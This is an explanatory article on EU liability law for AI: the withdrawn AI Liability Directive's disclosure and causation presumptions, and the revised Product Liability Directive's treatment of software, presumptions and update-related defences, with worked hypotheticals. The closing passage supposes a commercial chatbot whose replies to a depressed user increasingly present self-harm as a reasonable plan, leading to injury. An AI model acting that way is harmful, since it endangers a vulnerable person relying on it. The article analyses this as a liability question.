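# The withdrawn EU AI Liability Directive and the revised Product Liability Directive

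## What an injured person must prove, and why AI makes it hard

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Liability Directive and the revised Product Liability Directive on 28 September 2022. Both address who pays when artificial intelligence causes harm. The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for an injured person to prove that somebody's fault led an AI system to cause damage. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025 in *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025).

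The EU did adopt the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. In the first week of December 2026, a directive from 1985 therefore still governs every product on sale.

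A directive requires the governments of EU member states to achieve certain results through national law. The Commission proposes the text, and the elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers must both agree to it. They decide as equals, according to the European Parliament's summary of the AI Liability Directive, *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence* (2022). After adoption, each state has until a fixed date to pass or amend its laws to meet the directive's requirements, a step called transposition. For the Product Liability Directive, the date is 9 December 2026. An injured person then sues in a national court under national law. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly and needs no transposition.

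### Fault and defect

Both directives deal with liability outside contract. For example, a pedestrian hit by a delivery van may have a claim against the driver or the company that built the van, despite having no contract with either. The person seeking compensation is the claimant, and the person they seek it from is the defendant.

Most such claims rest on fault, meaning that the defendant caused the damage intentionally or carelessly. The claimant has to prove the damage, the fault, and the causal link between the two. Courts judge carelessness against a duty of care, a standard of conduct that the law sets to prevent damage. Sometimes a statute defines the duty, as traffic rules do. Often the judge has to work out afterwards what a prudent person would have done, according to *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the Commission's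 independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies.

Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove fault. Many national laws apply it to people who create a risk for the public, such as car owners, or who keep something they cannot fully control, such as an animal; both examples come from the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). EU law has applied strict liability to products since the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), the 1985 Directive. Article 4 requires the claimant to prove the damage, the defect, and the causal link between them. A product is defective when it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect, given how the producer presented it, its reasonably expected use, and when it went into circulation.

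Suppose a bicycle's front brake fails on a hill and the rider breaks a wrist. If the brake lever left the factory with a crack in it, the rider can claim from the manufacturer by proving the injury, the crack, and that the crack made the brake fail. Careful inspection is no defence, because the claim depends on whether the product was defective, not on how the manufacturer behaved. Now suppose the lever was sound and a repair shop left the cable loose. The product claim fails, because a producer is not liable if it shows that the defect probably arose after the product went into circulation. The rider has to claim against the shop instead and prove fault, which means showing that the mechanic did the job worse than a careful mechanic would have.

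A product liability claim does not require the claimant to argue about the defendant's conduct, but it is narrower than a fault claim. Under the 1985 Directive, the claimant can sue only producers, importers, firms that put their own brand on the product and, where nobody can identify the producer, suppliers. The Directive covers death, injury and damage to private property, but property damage only above a threshold of about EUR 500. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2022) notes that fault claims under national law reach a wider range of defendants and damage, and cover services as well as products.

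In either kind of claim, the burden of proof decides who loses when a fact stays uncertain, and it normally lies with the claimant. According to the Expert Group, judges in most continental systems traditionally look for near certainty, or at least a high degree of probability, while common-law courts require only a probability above 50%. A claimant who falls just short of the threshold gets nothing, even if the defendant was clearly negligent, while one who just clears it gets full compensation.

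Legislators can ease the claimant's burden of proof with a rebuttable presumption, which requires the court to accept a fact once the claimant has shown certain other facts, unless the defendant disproves it. Under Croatian law, for example, if damage occurs in connection with a dangerous thing or activity, the court treats that thing or activity as the cause until somebody proves otherwise. A full reversal of the burden goes further because the defendant must disprove the point from the start.

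### The step that AI obscures

When an AI system comes between a human act and the damage, the claimant in a fault claim must prove two causal links instead of one. *Commission revises liability rules* (Table.Media, 2022) gives the example of a self-steering sweeping robot that rams a baby carriage and injures the infant inside. Suppose the mother believes that the company running the robot was careless, perhaps by sending it into a street where its instructions ruled out its use. She must connect that decision to the robot's turn towards the carriage, and the turn to the injury. The second link is as clear as in any collision, but the first is harder to prove because it runs through the robot's software.

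The European Commission saw the problem in that first link. It wrote in recital 3 of its *AI Liability Directive* (2022) that opacity, autonomous behaviour and complexity may make the burden of proof "excessively difficult, if not impossible" to meet. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law.) The Commission thought it hardest to prove that a particular input for which the defendant is responsible led to the particular output that did the damage.

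One of these obstacles is opacity, which can make a defect hard and expensive to find. The Expert Group compared two smoke detectors that fail to sound in a fire. One has bad wiring, which anyone who opens the case can see. The other has an error in its firmware, the software built into the device, and finding it takes a careful analysis of the code and how it works with the hardware. If the system has also learned from data since it was switched on, even specialists may be unable to explain the criteria behind its decisions. The claimant must pay those specialists before knowing whether the case is any good. A court may order the loser to refund the cost, but the claimant cannot predict who will lose.

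Autonomy also makes fault harder to prove. A developer may have used the best available knowledge when releasing a system, and the system may later encounter situations that nobody programmed it for. Its behaviour in those situations need not result from a flaw in the original design, so it is hard to say what the developer should have done differently. The Expert Group suggested that the injured person may have to challenge an earlier decision instead, by arguing that somebody breached a duty of care in putting the system on the market at all, or in using it in the place where it did harm. Few settled standards exist for such decisions, and the group expected that they might take years to emerge.

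Proving who caused the harm is also harder when several firms are involved. For the sweeping robot, the candidates include the maker of the AI, the maker of the sensors, the fleet operator and the public utility that ordered the cleaning. The Expert Group considered a similar problem with an autonomous car that hits a tree. The car may have been badly designed, misread correct data or received false data. An update from the manufacturer or another company may have been faulty, or the owner may have failed to install an update that would have prevented the crash. National laws differ on who is liable when there are several possible causes and the true one remains unknown. In some countries nobody is liable, but in most, each possible wrongdoer is liable for the whole sum, which protects the victim at the expense of firms that may have done nothing wrong. Some newer approaches divide the compensation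 according to the probability that each party caused the harm.

The Expert Group examined national laws and use cases such as autonomous cars, smart homes and drones, and concluded that existing rules still gave victims "at least basic protection". Courts can accept the typical course of events as sufficient evidence, and some may hold a missing log file against whoever should have kept it. The group left open how far judges would use these tools when an AI system caused the harm. Its account is a reasoned forecast of how claims would proceed, which is weaker evidence than a record of failed claims.

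### What the 1985 Directive left unclear

A product claim seems better suited to harm from AI because the injured person does not have to find a careless human, but such a claim is uncertain under the 1985 Directive. Article 2 defines a product as "all movables", except farm produce and game, and adds electricity. It does not mention software. The sweeping robot is plainly a movable, with its programs inside it, but a program downloaded by itself is much harder to classify.

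The European Commission said in its *Questions and answers on the revision of the Product Liability Directive* (2022) that the old rules were also unclear about who is liable for defective software updates, defective machine learning algorithms, and digital services that a product needs in order to work. The defence that helped the bicycle manufacturer also fits software badly. It depends on the product's condition when it went into circulation, but a company may rewrite a robot's software many times after that. Another defence frees the producer from liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time of release could not have revealed the defect, though member states may exclude this defence.

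Proof is also difficult under the 1985 Product Liability Directive. The claimant need not show carelessness, but must show that the system was less safe than people may expect and that this caused the damage. A 2018 Commission evaluation found the Directive effective on the whole, but found the burden of proof hard to meet in complex cases, including those involving medicines and AI-enabled products. The new Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software as a product and adds presumptions to ease the burden of proof. The 1985 Directive still applies to products already on the market before 9 December 2026, and since claimants have ten years from a product's release to sue, courts may be applying it well into the 2030s.

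### Twenty-seven laws of fault

No equivalent of the 1985 Directive covers fault claims, so each member state has its own rules, except in a few fields such as data protection and competition law. Courts in Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary and Slovakia generally presume fault unless the defendant disproves it, but elsewhere the claimant usually has to prove it. German law limits property to physical things, so the destruction of data may not count as a property loss there, whereas Austria's definition can include intangibles. The law of the country where the damage occurs applies by default, so a company that sells the same robot across the EU faces 27 liability regimes.

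The Commission gave this as a central reason for acting. In a 2020 survey, 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other. In their national strategies, Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal had already mentioned plans to clarify liability, and the Commission expected such plans to make national laws diverge further. The Expert Group was more cautious about what harmonisation can achieve. It observed that experience with the 1985 Directive showed that harmonising only certain aspects of liability may not produce the same outcomes everywhere.

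### Why the AI Act does not fill the role

The AI Act is the EU's general law on the safety of AI. Its main duties concern high-risk AI systems, which belong to listed categories where failure could endanger people's safety or rights. These duties fall on the provider, who develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and on the deployer (the "user" in the 2022 proposal), who uses it professionally. Opponents of new liability rules cite the Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported an October 2026 debate in which the centre-right member of Parliament Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

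That rulebook is about prevention and punishment. Recital 2 of the 2022 proposal lists authorisations, checks, monitoring and administrative sanctions, and states that none of them compensates a person injured by an AI system. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has also been able to demand information from the companies behind general-purpose models and fine them, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, explained in the interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Those fines do not compensate the mother of the injured infant. Providers of high-risk systems must keep documentation and logs that could serve as evidence, but recital 16 of the proposal notes that the Act gives injured people no right to see them.

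The AI Act and national liability law support each other. A breach of the AI Act can count as fault in a national lawsuit because it is a breach of a legal duty, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a further reason to comply. This support is not yet in place for high-risk systems, because EU legislators have deferred the relevant duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

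### How the two proposals came about

Parliament asked for liability rules on robots and AI in February 2017. The Commission set up the Expert Group in March 2018, and its report appeared in November 2019. The group wanted strict liability for operators of technology that carries an increased risk to others, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces. It also wanted producers to be liable for defects that arise after sale, as long as they still controlled the updates. If a system kept no log, or its operator refused the victim reasonable access to one, courts should presume the facts that the missing data would have proved. The experts kept the general rule that victims must show what caused their harm, and they rejected legal personality for AI systems because an existing person or company can always bear the liability.

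On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament voted by 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask for a regulation along similar lines. Operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable, even if they had taken care. They would have to carry insurance and would pay up to EUR 2 million for death or injury and up to EUR 1 million for damage to property or for serious immaterial harm that led to economic loss. Operators of all other AI systems would be liable unless they proved that they were not at fault.

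The Commission went less far. Its public consultation, which closed in January 2022, drew 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most of the businesses that replied called strict liability disproportionate. The Commission also reasoned that AI products able to endanger the public at large were not yet widely available. On 28 September 2022, it published two proposals that kept strict liability for the makers of defective products and extended it to software. For fault-based claims against anyone else, the Commission left the 27 national laws in place but proposed to help claimants prove their case through court-ordered disclosure of evidence and rebuttable presumptions. A later review would decide whether strict liability was needed.

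## The AI Liability Directive: court-ordered disclosure and presumed causation

Most of the AI Liability Directive's effect would have come from two of its nine articles. Article 3 would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about an AI system. Article 4 would have made courts presume one part of the causal link between a defendant's fault and the damage. Neither article would have created a new right to compensation. National law would still have decided what counted as fault and damage, and how certain the judge had to be.

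### Disclosure of evidence

Article 3 lets injured people ask a court for access to the records that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, even before they sue. The European Commission reasoned that so many people work on a high-risk system that an injured person may not know whom to sue, and that early disclosure would also prevent hopeless claims. Someone who has not yet sued must first ask the company for the evidence and be refused, but a claimant with a lawsuit under way can ask the court directly.

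The court can address the order to the provider, to anyone else with a provider's obligations under the AI Act, or to the deployer, whether or not they are the defendant. A claimant who sues a deployer can therefore obtain records from the company that built the system, but only after making all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the deployer.

A person requesting disclosure must present facts and evidence that make a claim for damages plausible. The court may then order disclosure only of what is necessary and proportionate to support that claim, such as the parts of a data set that would show a breach of the AI Act. The judge must weigh trade secrets but can still order their disclosure, and can limit who reads the documents and who attends the hearings. A claimant can also ask the court to make a company preserve evidence, and the company must be able to challenge any order.

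If a defendant disobeys the court's order, Article 3(5) requires the court to presume that the defendant breached the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant can still rebut this. The presumption applies only to a defendant in a claim for damages, so a third party's disobedience does not trigger it. A company's refusal before the matter reached a court does not trigger it either.

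Article 3 covers only high-risk systems because the Commission did not want to push the makers of other systems into keeping records that the AI Act does not require. Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, called this limit the biggest problem with the disclosure procedure. Hacker noted that the drafts of the AI Act then under negotiation exempted self-driving cars from the core duties and left out most insurance pricing. The AI Act sorts systems by their risk to society as a whole, so a system that badly harms five people in a million may not count as high-risk, even though those five people need compensation as much as anyone else.

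Hacker also doubted that many claimants could show a plausible case before seeing the evidence, since a similar threshold in EU anti-discrimination law often defeats claimants. Hacker would require only proof of damage and of an AI system's involvement, unless the claimant is a competitor who may be after trade secrets. A court can order a company to disclose only evidence "at its disposal", so a provider that broke the AI Act by keeping no logs may have nothing to hand over. Hacker would extend the disclosure duty to records that the company should have kept, and the Expert Group's presumption for missing logs would have gone further.

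### The presumed causal link

Article 4 concerns the link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. "Output" here includes a failure to produce one, such as an alarm that stays silent. The court must presume this link if three conditions hold:

1. The claimant has proved the defendant's fault, or the court has presumed it because the defendant disobeyed a disclosure order. The fault must be a breach of a duty of care that directly aims to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
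2. In the circumstances, it is reasonably likely that the fault influenced the output.
3. The claimant has proved that the output gave rise to the damage.

The claimant therefore still has to establish the fault and prove that the output caused the damage. Recitals 22 and 25 explain which faults qualify. Failing to file documents with an authority does not qualify, because the filing rule does not directly protect anyone from physical injury and the missing documents are unlikely to have changed what the system did. Running a system outside the area where it is allowed to operate does qualify if the damage happens there. The sweeping robot that hit a baby carriage would be an example if its instructions ruled out that street. The mother would have to prove that the operator ignored the instructions and that the robot injured her child. If the presumption applied, the court would accept that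 sending the robot there led to its turn towards the carriage, unless the operator showed that its fault could not have caused the injury.

The rules vary with the defendant and the type of system:

| Defendant | Fault that counts | When the presumption applies |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Breach of the AI Act's rules on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or corrective action | Unless the defendant shows that the claimant can reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link |
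| Deployer of a high-risk system | Ignoring the instructions for use, including those on monitoring or suspending the system, or feeding it irrelevant data | Same exception as for providers |
| Provider or deployer of any other system | Breach of any duty of care that directly aims to prevent the damage | Only if the court finds it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link |
| Private user | Breach of a duty of care, as above | Only if the user materially interfered with how the system operates, or had to set its operating conditions, could have done so, and did not |

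The exception for high-risk systems gives companies a reason to keep good records and share them, because a claimant who can prove the causal link from those records does not need the presumption. The rule for private users protects people who buy a product and simply switch it on. Hacker gives the example of an owner who would lose this protection by putting an AI lawnmower on a gravel path, where it flings a pebble at a pedestrian.

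### A rejected job applicant

The European Student Think Tank's *Closing the gap* (2025) lists employment among the eight main areas of high-risk AI. Suppose an employer uses an automated filter to screen applications for an engineering job. A software company built the filter and trained it mostly on applications from men. The filter rejects a well-qualified woman and emails her the refusal, and nobody at the employer ever reads her application.

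She first needs a claim under national law. Under the proposal, each country decides whether losing a job, or the chance of one, counts as damage. The Commission expected people in some countries to be able to claim for breaches of the rights to equality and non-discrimination.

She asks the software company for its records on the training data, and it refuses. She then goes to court with evidence that she met every requirement in the advertisement, that she was rejected two minutes after applying at midnight, and that a male classmate with lower marks got an interview. If the judge finds her claim plausible, the company may have to disclose how many women's applications it used and how it checked for bias, but probably not the whole data set.

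She now sues the software company and uses those records to argue that the training data fell short of the AI Act's quality criteria. She will probably have to pay an expert to prove this, but if the company defies a disclosure order during the lawsuit, the court presumes the breach. She must also persuade the court that the rules on training data are directly intended to prevent this kind of damage, which seems a fair reading when the damage is discrimination.

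Next, the court must find it reasonably likely that the poor data influenced her rejection. A filter trained on few women's applications may well score them badly, and her qualifications suggest no other obvious reason for the rejection. She must also prove that the rejection caused her damage. This is easy if she claims only for the lost interview, because no human made any decision. Claiming the lost salary is much harder, since 200 other people may have wanted the job, and Article 4 does not help her prove that she would have got it.

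Once she has done this, the court presumes that the poor data led to the rejection. Without Article 4, she would have to prove that a better-trained filter would have let her through. Even good systems make mistakes, as Hacker observed of a similar case in which a bank's face recognition software mistakes a customer for a robber. The presumption means that the company has to disprove the link instead. It might retrain the filter on balanced data, run her application again, and show that the filter still rejects her.

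How much this helps depends on how hard the causal link is to prove with full access to the evidence. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) examines the difficulties an expert still faces when a cooperative defendant hands over documentation, training data and logs, and attributes them partly to the systems' opacity and unpredictability. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, pointed out that technical explanations of an AI system rarely prove conclusively that it caused a specific harm. Such explanations would count for more under Article 4, where the claimant needs to show only that an influence is reasonably likely. The claimant must still prove fault, however, and O'Shaughnessy noted that developers have no widely accepted practice for using these explanations, so an expert would struggle to say that a particular developer fell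 short of one.

Her claim against the employer is weaker. If the filter's instructions told the employer to have a recruiter check every rejection and the employer never did, it breached its duties as a deployer. But the recruiter would have seen the rejection only after the filter produced it, so the employer can reply that the output would have been the same. The applicant needs to prove that a recruiter would have reversed the rejection, which Article 4 does not presume. Hacker concluded that the rule for deployers therefore fails to achieve its purpose. This goes slightly too far, because the rule also covers deployers who should have suspended a system. If earlier complaints should have led the employer to switch the filter off, doing so would have prevented the output.

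### When a manager makes the decision

The proposal would not cover the applicant's claim if the filter instead gave her a low score and recommended rejection, and a manager considered the recommendation and turned her down. Recital 15 excludes damage that follows from a human assessment and a human act or omission where the AI system "only provided information or advice". Although the training data would be just as poor and she would lose the same interview, she would get neither the disclosure order nor the presumption and would have to rely on whatever national law offers.

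The Commission reasoned that the damage can then be traced to a human act, with no AI output between the two, so causation is no harder to prove than in a case without AI. This is true if she sues the employer over the manager's decision, because the manager plainly turned her down. But if she sues the software company, whose fault lies in the training data, the filter's output still stands between that fault and her loss. She has to prove that the poor data lowered her score, which is as difficult as before. The manager's involvement makes causation harder to prove, because she also has to show that the manager would have invited her if the score had been higher.

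Even against the employer, she has to show that the manager was careless to trust the score, which may be harder than proving causation. Hacker argued that a failure to supervise an AI system is harder to prove than a breach of duty in a non-technical setting, and that standards for proper supervision are lacking.

The exclusion could also have removed a large share of cases, because many important decisions involve human review and the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Hacker warned that companies could have staff rubber-stamp the output to avoid liability, and that even conscientious reviewers may defer to a machine, although researchers disagree about how strong this tendency is. EU data protection law has a similar rule for fully automated decisions, and the authorities and some courts have said that a decision falls outside that rule only if the human involvement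 is substantive. A court could read recital 15 in the same way, since it refers to a human "assessment". But the applicant would then need to know whether the manager really assessed her application, and the evidence may be in the records she can no longer ask the court to disclose.

### Why the Commission chose the least intrusive tool

The Commission compared three options. The first would only have eased the burden of proof. The second would also have introduced strict liability and compulsory insurance for AI uses with a particular risk profile. The Commission chose the third, which eased the burden of proof immediately and left strict liability and insurance to a later review. Article 5 set that review for five years after the transposition deadline, which was two years after the directive's entry into force, so injured people would have waited at least seven years for even a proposal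 on strict liability. In the meantime, member states would have reported data on how the rules were working, and they could have kept or adopted national rules more favourable to claimants, including strict liability.

The Commission called rebuttable presumptions the "least interventionist tool". Most national legal systems already use them, so the directive could add them without redefining fault or damage in 27 countries. The Commission rejected a full reversal of the burden of proof because this would expose companies to higher liability risks and might slow innovation. It aimed to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies.

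Hacker called the result "half-hearted". The Commission had concentrated on the link between fault and output, but the fault itself would often be just as hard for claimants to prove. Hacker proposed strict liability for high-risk systems that should never cause harm, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. Other systems, such as credit scoring, inevitably disadvantage some people because they are used to rank and reject them. For these, courts would presume both the fault or defect and the causal link, and the company could rebut either presumption. A recruitment filter seems to belong in this group, so an applicant would no longer need an expert to prove that the training data was poor. Hacker also wanted a single regulation instead of two directives, because national rules would otherwise continue to diverge.

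The disagreement here is partly about the goal. If equal protection is enough, it is reasonable to limit the presumption to the step that AI obscures, though recital 15 falls short of that goal in claims against providers. Hacker's scheme goes beyond equal protection, and businesses had already told the Commission they opposed a complete shift of the burden of proof.

### The 2024 update

The final AI Act differed from the draft the proposal relied on, so in July 2024 the European Commission circulated an updated text to the member states. The update replaced "user" with "deployer" and corrected the references to the AI Act's articles. It also tightened the rule on input data, so that a deployer would be at fault for feeding a system data that was not "sufficiently representative", as well as irrelevant data. A separate point covered the duties to monitor a system and to suspend it when appropriate,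 which the 2022 text had included in the duty to follow the instructions.

The update kept the three conditions for the presumption and the five-year wait for a review. Article 4 still linked the deployer's fault only to the output, so the new point on monitoring did not help a claimant who had to prove that a human check would have reversed a decision. The update also left Recital 15 unchanged except for the word "user".

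## The Product Liability Directive: when software and AI count as defective products

The rejected job applicant would get nothing under the Product Liability Directive, because it does not count discrimination alone as damage. Someone who is injured by a robot, or who loses family photos because a program deletes them, has a better chance of compensation. Article 3 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets one level of protection for the whole EU, and member states may offer neither more nor less unless the text allows it. People can still bring claims based on fault or on a contract under national law.

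The Directive covers products that companies place on the market, or first put to commercial use, after 8 December 2026. The 2024 text had "after 9 December". Because the 1985 Directive still covers products released before 9 December, neither law would have covered a product released on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May 2026.

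### Software, services and information

Article 4 defines a product as any movable and, unlike the 1985 Directive, includes software by name. A program counts whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Recital 13 lists AI systems as an example of software and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer.

Information is not a product, so nobody is liable under the Directive for the content of an e-book, a film or source code alone. A design file for a 3D printer is a product, because it controls the machine that makes the object. If an error in the file leaves a printed chair leg too thin, a person who falls off the chair can claim compensation from the company that supplied the file.

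Services as such also fall outside the Directive. But a digital service counts as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it, as with live traffic data in a navigation system. Internet access does not count, because the manufacturer does not control it. However, a product that becomes dangerous when the connection drops may be defective.

The Directive exempts open-source software, whose code anyone may use, change and share, if the developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer publishes such a program for detecting faces and a company builds it into a robot that it sells, the company is liable for the program but the volunteer is not. Supply becomes commercial when the developer charges for the software, or takes personal data and uses it for more than improving the software's security or compatibility, so a free program can still be commercial.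 Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, doubted that a free tool on a company's website would qualify for the exemption, but was not certain.

### The safety that people may expect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts assess what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the injured person expected. They consider the product's presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as misuse by children or by a user who loses concentration. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable danger in the manual.

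Some of the factors that a court must consider under Article 7 are aimed at software: how other devices may affect the product, whether it meets cybersecurity requirements, and how its ability to keep learning affects it. The court also considers when the product left the manufacturer's control, which may be years after the sale because control lasts while the manufacturer authorises changes to the product or can supply updates for it.

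When an AI system causes harm through behaviour it has learned, the claimant still has to show that the system was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Article 7 of the directive, which is binding, makes learning only one of the circumstances considered in deciding whether a product is defective. Under recital 32, which is not binding, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should "remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Read alone, the recital would make the manufacturer liable for any harm that results from learned behaviour.

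That standard is hard to define for AI. The Directive leaves open whether patients may expect a diagnostic system to match an average doctor or a very good one. An older system is not defective just because a better one is on the market.

### Who pays

The manufacturer is liable, and so is a company that puts its own brand on somebody else's product. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer built the component in or agreed to its integration. The claimant can claim full compensation from either company, and national law determines how they share it. A contract with the customer cannot exclude this liability.

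If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the authorised representative, a firm in the EU that the manufacturer has appointed for tasks such as safety compliance. If neither exists, liability falls on the fulfilment service provider, a company that stores, packs or ships the product. If the claimant cannot identify any of these companies in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of the claimant's request. The same rule covers an online marketplace that leads an average consumer to believe the product comes from the marketplace itself.

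A business that only uses an AI system is not on the list of liable parties, so an injured person has to prove under national law that the business was at fault. The business can become a manufacturer by developing a system for its own use, or by substantially modifying one and putting the result on the market or into service.

### Which damage counts

Only natural persons can claim for their own damage. The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. Recital 21 describes such damage as harm that affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment, which leaves out ordinary distress. According to *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a June 2026 survey by the law firm Jones Day, Lithuania's draft law dropped the words "medically recognised", so it may have allowed more claims.

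People can claim for property damage of any value, because the old EUR 500 threshold is gone. The defective product itself and property used only for work are excluded. Coverage for data is narrower, since it excludes any data used for work. If a faulty program ruins a laptop that a wedding photographer uses both at home and for work, the photographer can claim for the laptop but not for the clients' pictures on it. Destroyed private files are covered unless the owner can restore them at no cost.

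Compensation covers financial losses that follow from this damage, such as lost wages after an injury. National law determines whether victims also receive money for pain and suffering. Victims cannot claim under the directive for purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applied these rules to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable if a defect in the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses the customer's money.

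### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Article 9 lets a claimant with a plausible case obtain relevant evidence from the defendant, within much the same limits as in the withdrawn proposal. If the defendant produces thousands of pages of test logs, the court can order it to present them in an understandable form. The defendant can also request evidence from the claimant. Unlike the proposal, Article 9 applies only once a lawsuit is under way and only between its parties.

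Article 10 then adds five presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut:

| What has to be established | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence under Article 9 | Defect |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement that aims to prevent the damage in question | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Defect |
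| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The presumption for excessive difficulties matters most for AI. Recital 48's examples of complexity include machine learning and any causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining an AI system's inner workings. The claimant must argue that proof is too difficult but does not have to prove the difficulty or explain how the system works. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, whereas many national courts would otherwise require a high degree of probability.

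How much this reduces what a claimant must prove depends on the country. The Directive does not define "likely". Irish courts, like other common-law courts, already require only that a fact be more probable than not, so "likely" must mean something less there if the presumption is to make a difference.

Jones Day warned that makers of complex products will have to prove their products are safe before the claimant has proved a defect, and reported that Sweden regards the presumptions as a reversal of the burden of proof in practice. This overstates Article 10(4), because the claimant must first show that a defect is likely, and the company can dispute both that likelihood and the difficulty of proof. The Swedish and Finnish drafts may still be more generous to claimants than the Directive. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) pointed out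 that both dropped the word "excessive" from the difficulty a claimant must show. Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that the Directive does not expressly permit states to vary this threshold, so courts may have to decide whether they can.

### Defences and control over updates

The Directive keeps the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. The test is whether the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere could have revealed the defect, regardless of what the company knew. This test also applies while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. For example, a company that released a product in 2027 and could still update it in 2029 cannot rely on the state of knowledge in 2027 if researchers found a way to detect the defect in between. Finland plans to continue excluding this defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetically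 engineered products.

It is less clear how the defence applies when everyone knows that a type of AI sometimes behaves unpredictably but nobody could have found the particular fault. Under the Directive, the defence depends on whether the defect was discoverable, which favours a company that tested thoroughly. A claimant can reply that the defect was the lack of protection against unpredictable behaviour, and that this was already known.

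A manufacturer can still defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the cause is within the manufacturer's control and is software, a related digital service, a substantial modification, or a lack of updates needed for safety. The Directive does not require manufacturers to supply updates, but one that leaves a known security hole open may have to pay for the damage. A manufacturer is not liable for a missing update if it offered the necessary update and the owner did not install it.

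The Directive sets no date on which a manufacturer's control ends. On the wording of Article 4, a product remains within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer can still send updates, even after it has announced that support has stopped.

### A home robot after a faulty update

Suppose Anna buys a home robot in March 2027. It carries laundry between rooms and uses cameras to avoid people. The manufacturer is in South Korea, a Dutch company imported the robot, and a small Estonian firm wrote the navigation software. One night in February 2028, the robot installs an update from the manufacturer. The next morning, it drives into Anna while she is kneeling. The collision breaks her collarbone and crushes her phone, and the robot stops working.

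She can claim for her medical costs, lost wages and phone, but not for the robot. The Dutch importer is the easiest company to sue. However, a defendant only has to disclose evidence at its disposal, and the importer may have none of the test records for the update, so she sues the manufacturer as well.

Anna first argues that a robot designed to avoid people obviously malfunctioned when it hit one. The manufacturer replies that she moved suddenly into its path. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, where nobody disputes the defect, so a court may find the robot's malfunction not obvious enough. A Swedish court might be more receptive, since Jones Day reads Sweden's draft as allowing the presumption of defectiveness even when the parties disagree about the malfunction.

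She then obtains the test results and the robot's logs. Her expert can see that the update changed the part of the software that detects people, but cannot say why the robot failed to detect her. Anna points out that the robot ran for eleven months without a collision, that it hit her hours after the update, and that 60 other owners reported similar accidents that week. The court could well find that further proof is excessively difficult and that a defect is likely, and so presume the defect. Broken bones are a typical result of a robot failing to detect people, so the court can also presume the causal link. The manufacturer might rebut this by using the camera recording to show that the robot had already stopped and Anna fell against it.

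The manufacturer cannot defend itself by proving that the robot was sound in March 2027, because the faulty update was software within its control. The same would be true if the Estonian firm had sent the update with the manufacturer's consent. The importer loses the defence too, although it had nothing to do with the update. Under the 1985 Directive, the manufacturer and the importer could both have argued that the defect arose after the sale.

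### A chatbot and a book with the same words

Suppose a man with depression talks to a commercial chatbot every night for a month. He tells it that he is in danger. Its replies increasingly present self-harm as a reasonable plan, and one night he injures himself badly. Another person reads the same sentences in an e-book and also injures himself badly.

A reader harmed by an e-book's content cannot bring a product liability claim, because recital 13 excludes the content of digital files from the directive. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result for print in 2021, when it held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because its health column gave harmful advice about treating pain with grated horseradish.

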